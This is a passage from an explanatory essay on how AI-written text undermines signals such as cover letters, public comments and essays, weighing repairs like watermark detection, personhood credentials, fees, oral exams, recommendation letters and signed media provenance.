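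If the words a watermark favours make up 65% of a watermarked text, a 200-word text contains 130 of them. Fewer than one in 50,000 human texts of that length would contain at least that many by chance. A 20-word text contains 13, and about 13% of human texts of that length would contain at least that many by chance. Short texts therefore often contain too little evidence to show whether they are watermarked.

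OpenAI's textGrain, released in October 2026, is also less reliable on short passages. Desmarais reports in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.'s New Rules* that it detected about 95% of marked passages of roughly 300 words, but only 80% of those half as long. OpenAI set the detector so that it would mistakenly flag about 1% of unmarked passages.

Editing weakens the watermark quickly. Each word choice depends on the words before it, so changing one word can disrupt the watermark at several points. In longer passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing up to 25% cut it to 17%. Detection is also less reliable for recipes and mathematics, where a model has fewer suitable words to choose from.

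An employer couldn't use OpenAI's detector to check a cover letter, because OpenAI gives access only to approved researchers and expert organisations while it studies the tool's reliability (Cybernews, *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch*). Aaronson told EUobserver that he was "disappointed" by the lack of effective detectors for the public (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise their own creations*).

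### Proving who sent something

An agency has to check identities to find out whether ten thousand comments came from ten thousand people, even if it knows which comments AI wrote.

A personhood credential is a proposed way for websites to verify that a user is a real person without collecting names. A government office, for example, could check a woman's passport and give her one digital credential. When she comments on a draft regulation, the agency's website could confirm that she is a real person who hasn't already commented, without learning who she is. Under this system, the student who sent more than 7 million net neutrality comments in 2017 would have needed a separate credential for each one.

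People could still sell or lend their credentials, and a credential is only as reliable as the identity check made before it was issued. Ferrara describes a demonstration on a Reddit forum in January 2024 in which users generated an invented person and proof of that person's identity. An office that accepted photographs of documents by email might therefore issue credentials to people who don't exist. The office could require everyone to come in person, but that would be harder for people who live far away or have no passport.

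A badge of identity also becomes useless if the organisation that issues it stops checking identities. Twitter's blue check mark used to mean that the company had confirmed who ran an account. In November 2022, Twitter began selling the check mark for $8 a month. Within days, an account with one posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced free insulin.

### Why a fee can't replace the letter

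In the earlier example, a tailored letter cost an able applicant $10 in time and effort and a less able one $40, until AI cut the cost to $1 for both. The employer might try to restore the signal by charging a fee. An applicant still gains $25 if she is convinced that he is able, and $7.50 if she thinks there is a 30% chance that he is.

| What the employer asks for | Cost to the able applicant | Cost to the less able applicant | Who applies |
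|---|---|---|---|
| A letter written by hand | $10 | $40 | Only the able one |
| A letter, with AI allowed | $1 | $1 | Both |
| The same letter and a $5 fee | $6 | $6 | Both |
| The same letter and a $30 fee | $31 | $31 | Neither |
| A supervised task | $10 | $40 | Only the able one |

A fee of any size fails because the able applicant and the less able one still face the same cost and the same reward, so the able one has no extra reason to apply. In practice, a fee would favour people with money.

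A supervised task works because less able applicants can't get a chatbot to do the difficult part. But the employer has to pay for the supervision. If she can afford to test only ten of a hundred applicants, she needs some other way to choose the ten.

A flat fee can still be useful when people have different amounts to gain. For example, a $10 fee would deter an applicant who values an interview at $5, but not one who values it at $25. A fee can also deter weak submissions if the institution is good at recognising them. Suppose publication is worth $1,000 to an author. A $100 fee is worth paying for a paper with a 30% chance of acceptance, but not for one with a 3% chance. This only works if authors have a fair idea of how good their papers are.

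The 2026 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence charged $100 per paper but waived the fee if none of the paper's authors had submitted another. The fee fell on people who submitted many papers and spared a newcomer who submitted only one.

Limits on submissions work similarly, because people who can send only a few have a reason to choose their best. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health has accepted at most six grant applications a year from each lead researcher, after some had submitted more than 40 in one round. The computer vision conference CVPR allowed each author up to 25 papers in 2025. Few people write that many, so a limit that high can stop extreme cases but not a general rise in submissions.

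Institutions can also reduce the reward for bad submissions. The maintainers of curl did this when they stopped paying for bug reports, though a refundable deposit might have been fairer to careful reporters. Suppose a correct report earns $500 and the sender of a wrong one loses a $50 deposit. On average, a careful researcher who is right 80% of the time gains $390 per report, while someone who is right 5% of the time loses $22.50. But a talented teenager without $50 couldn't take part.

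### Tests that people take in person

Some institutions have stopped relying on text that people write unsupervised. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour cite reports from 2026 that colleges were replacing written assignments with oral exams, and that employers were giving cover letters less weight than interviews, live tests and trial periods at work. By August, at least one newsroom that was receiving too many AI-written pitches had told reporters to pitch stories by phone.

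A conversation is hard to fake because each question can depend on the previous answer. An editor can ask a reporter who else she has spoken to and what they said. It is too early to know whether these changes lead to better stories or hiring decisions.

They also take time. An examiner who spends 20 minutes with each of 200 students needs about 67 hours. Some people, such as a student who stammers or a reporter who is deaf, do worse in conversation for reasons unrelated to their work. An employer who bars AI from a test may learn little about how well people would do a job in which everyone uses it.

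### Why a recommendation can survive AI

In a column for Knowledge at Wharton, Kessler proposes replacing the cover letter with the letter of recommendation. He argues that the recommendation's value has always come from the recommender's willingness to risk their reputation, not from the effort of writing it, since many recommenders use a template or ask the candidate for a first draft.

Suppose a professor values getting a student hired at $20, and writing a letter takes $15 worth of her time. If she recommends an unsuitable student, there is a 50% chance that the firm finds out and ignores her next five recommendations. That would cost her $100, so her expected loss is $50, and recommending him leaves her $45 worse off overall. If a chatbot drafts the letter and cuts her time to $1, she is still $31 worse off, so she refuses to recommend him.

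AI therefore hardly affects this signal as long as the professor cares about future students and the firm remembers who recommended whom. If she is about to retire, she may recommend anyone. The firm also has to verify that the letter is from her, because a chatbot can easily invent both a professor and her letter.

Kessler and Sara Heller of the University of Michigan tested the value of recommendations among young people who had been in a New York City summer jobs programme. They randomly chose who was eligible for a letter and asked supervisors to rate the workers they thought deserved one. The researchers then turned the positive ratings into letters. Receiving a letter raised a worker's earnings by an estimated 4.9% over the next four years.

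The supervisors had not written the letters themselves, which supports Kessler's view that the effort of writing doesn't matter much. But the trial took place before ChatGPT, when employers had less reason to doubt that a letter was real.

Editors and lawyers similarly stake their reputations when they publish an article or sign a court filing. Readers who worry about fakes may value a newspaper more for this reason, as the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment suggested.

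### When a repair loses one of the old purposes

A student essay shows a teacher what the student knows, and writing it teaches the student to build an argument. When students had to write their own essays, teachers could set the same assignment even if they disagreed about which purpose mattered more. Once AI can write the essay, they have to choose. An oral exam lets the teacher see what the student knows, but the student no longer practises organising a three-thousand-word argument. A chatbot that questions the student about her argument may help her learn, but it won't show the teacher what she can do alone.

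AI separates a text from the work of writing it, which in turn separates the purposes that work used to serve together. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour call this second-order decoupling.

Even without AI, a new way of producing a signal can force an institution to decide what the signal is for. In 2011, Barack Obama was abroad when he authorised an autopen to sign a bill into law. The signature was valid if its purpose is only to confirm the president's decision, since Obama had made the decision himself, but not if the president must sign in person for a bill to become law. This question didn't need an answer while presidents signed everything by hand. Government lawyers had already taken the first view in 2005.

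The same choice arises for doctoral degrees. One proposal would let students earn a mathematics doctorate by showing expertise in a rigorous examination, even if AI had produced the results in their thesis. Students would still learn, and examiners would still have good evidence of their expertise, but the thesis would no longer have to be the student's own discovery.

An institution can reasonably give up one purpose of a process, but Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour worry that institutions will lose some purposes without deciding to. Teachers, editors and employers notice at once when they can no longer judge a text, and they are usually the people who redesign the process. A student who never learns to build an argument may not notice for years, and she has little say in how the university examines her.

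An institution may also start to treat the text as the only purpose of writing. Hospitals are adopting AI systems that write doctors' notes. Writing a note makes a trainee weigh the symptoms and commit to a diagnosis, which a hospital may overlook if it sees the note as just a record. Similarly, a journal that can't tell who did the thinking behind a paper may decide that this doesn't matter as long as the paper is good.

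Mathematicians have begun to discuss these questions openly. In September 2026, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest awards in mathematics, argued in a statement that solving problems is mainly a means to understanding. They questioned whether people would still get the training that comes from finding solutions as AI supplies more of them. Fields medallists have influence, and Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour want people with less of it to have a real part in such decisions too. In a university, that would include the students.

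### Who pays for restored reliability

Ferrara's "epistemic tax" includes the money companies spend on verification and the extra work newsrooms do to authenticate material under tighter deadlines.

Reliable records can endanger privacy. A bystander who films a police officer beating someone may want to prove that the video is real without revealing where she lives. C2PA's standard lets devices leave information such as location outside the signed part so that people can remove it later, but this also allowed Golaszewski and colleagues to insert a false location unnoticed. They suggest using additional signatures to let people remove information without making such changes possible, which could reduce the conflict between reliability and privacy.

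People without the right equipment may also be at a disadvantage. Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline camera can't provide high-confidence records without secure hardware. If viewers come to expect a signature, a genuine video from a cheap or old phone will look suspicious. The researchers call for research and public education to keep unsigned material from losing credibility.

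Recommendations, like reputation scores on Freelancer.com, are hard for newcomers to get. A worker without connections has to find someone the employer trusts who also knows her work. This gives established universities, newspapers and companies more power, because they decide who to vouch for.

### The case for accountable sources

AI may improve people's habits if it makes them ask who is responsible for a claim. An anonymous video or a fluent letter from a stranger was never very strong evidence, and people who judged such things by how they looked were often wrong. A named reporter, by contrast, can lose her job if she invents a story, and her readers know where to complain. Habgood-Coote's argument that recordings always depended on social norms also supports this view.

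Accountable sources can also be slow or unwilling to report the truth. The reporter who recorded Japanese finance official Junichi Fukuda worked for the broadcaster TV Asahi, where a superior declined to run her story. She took the recording to a weekly magazine, which published it. She still needed an institution, but she could choose among several that competed with one another.

Institutions can also vouch for people who have nobody else to ask. The researchers asked the young New York workers' supervisors for letters, so the workers didn't need the confidence or contacts to ask themselves. But when Kessler invited some of the recipients to apply for a short job with him, only 41% included their letter. People who have never benefited from a reference may not know how much one can help.
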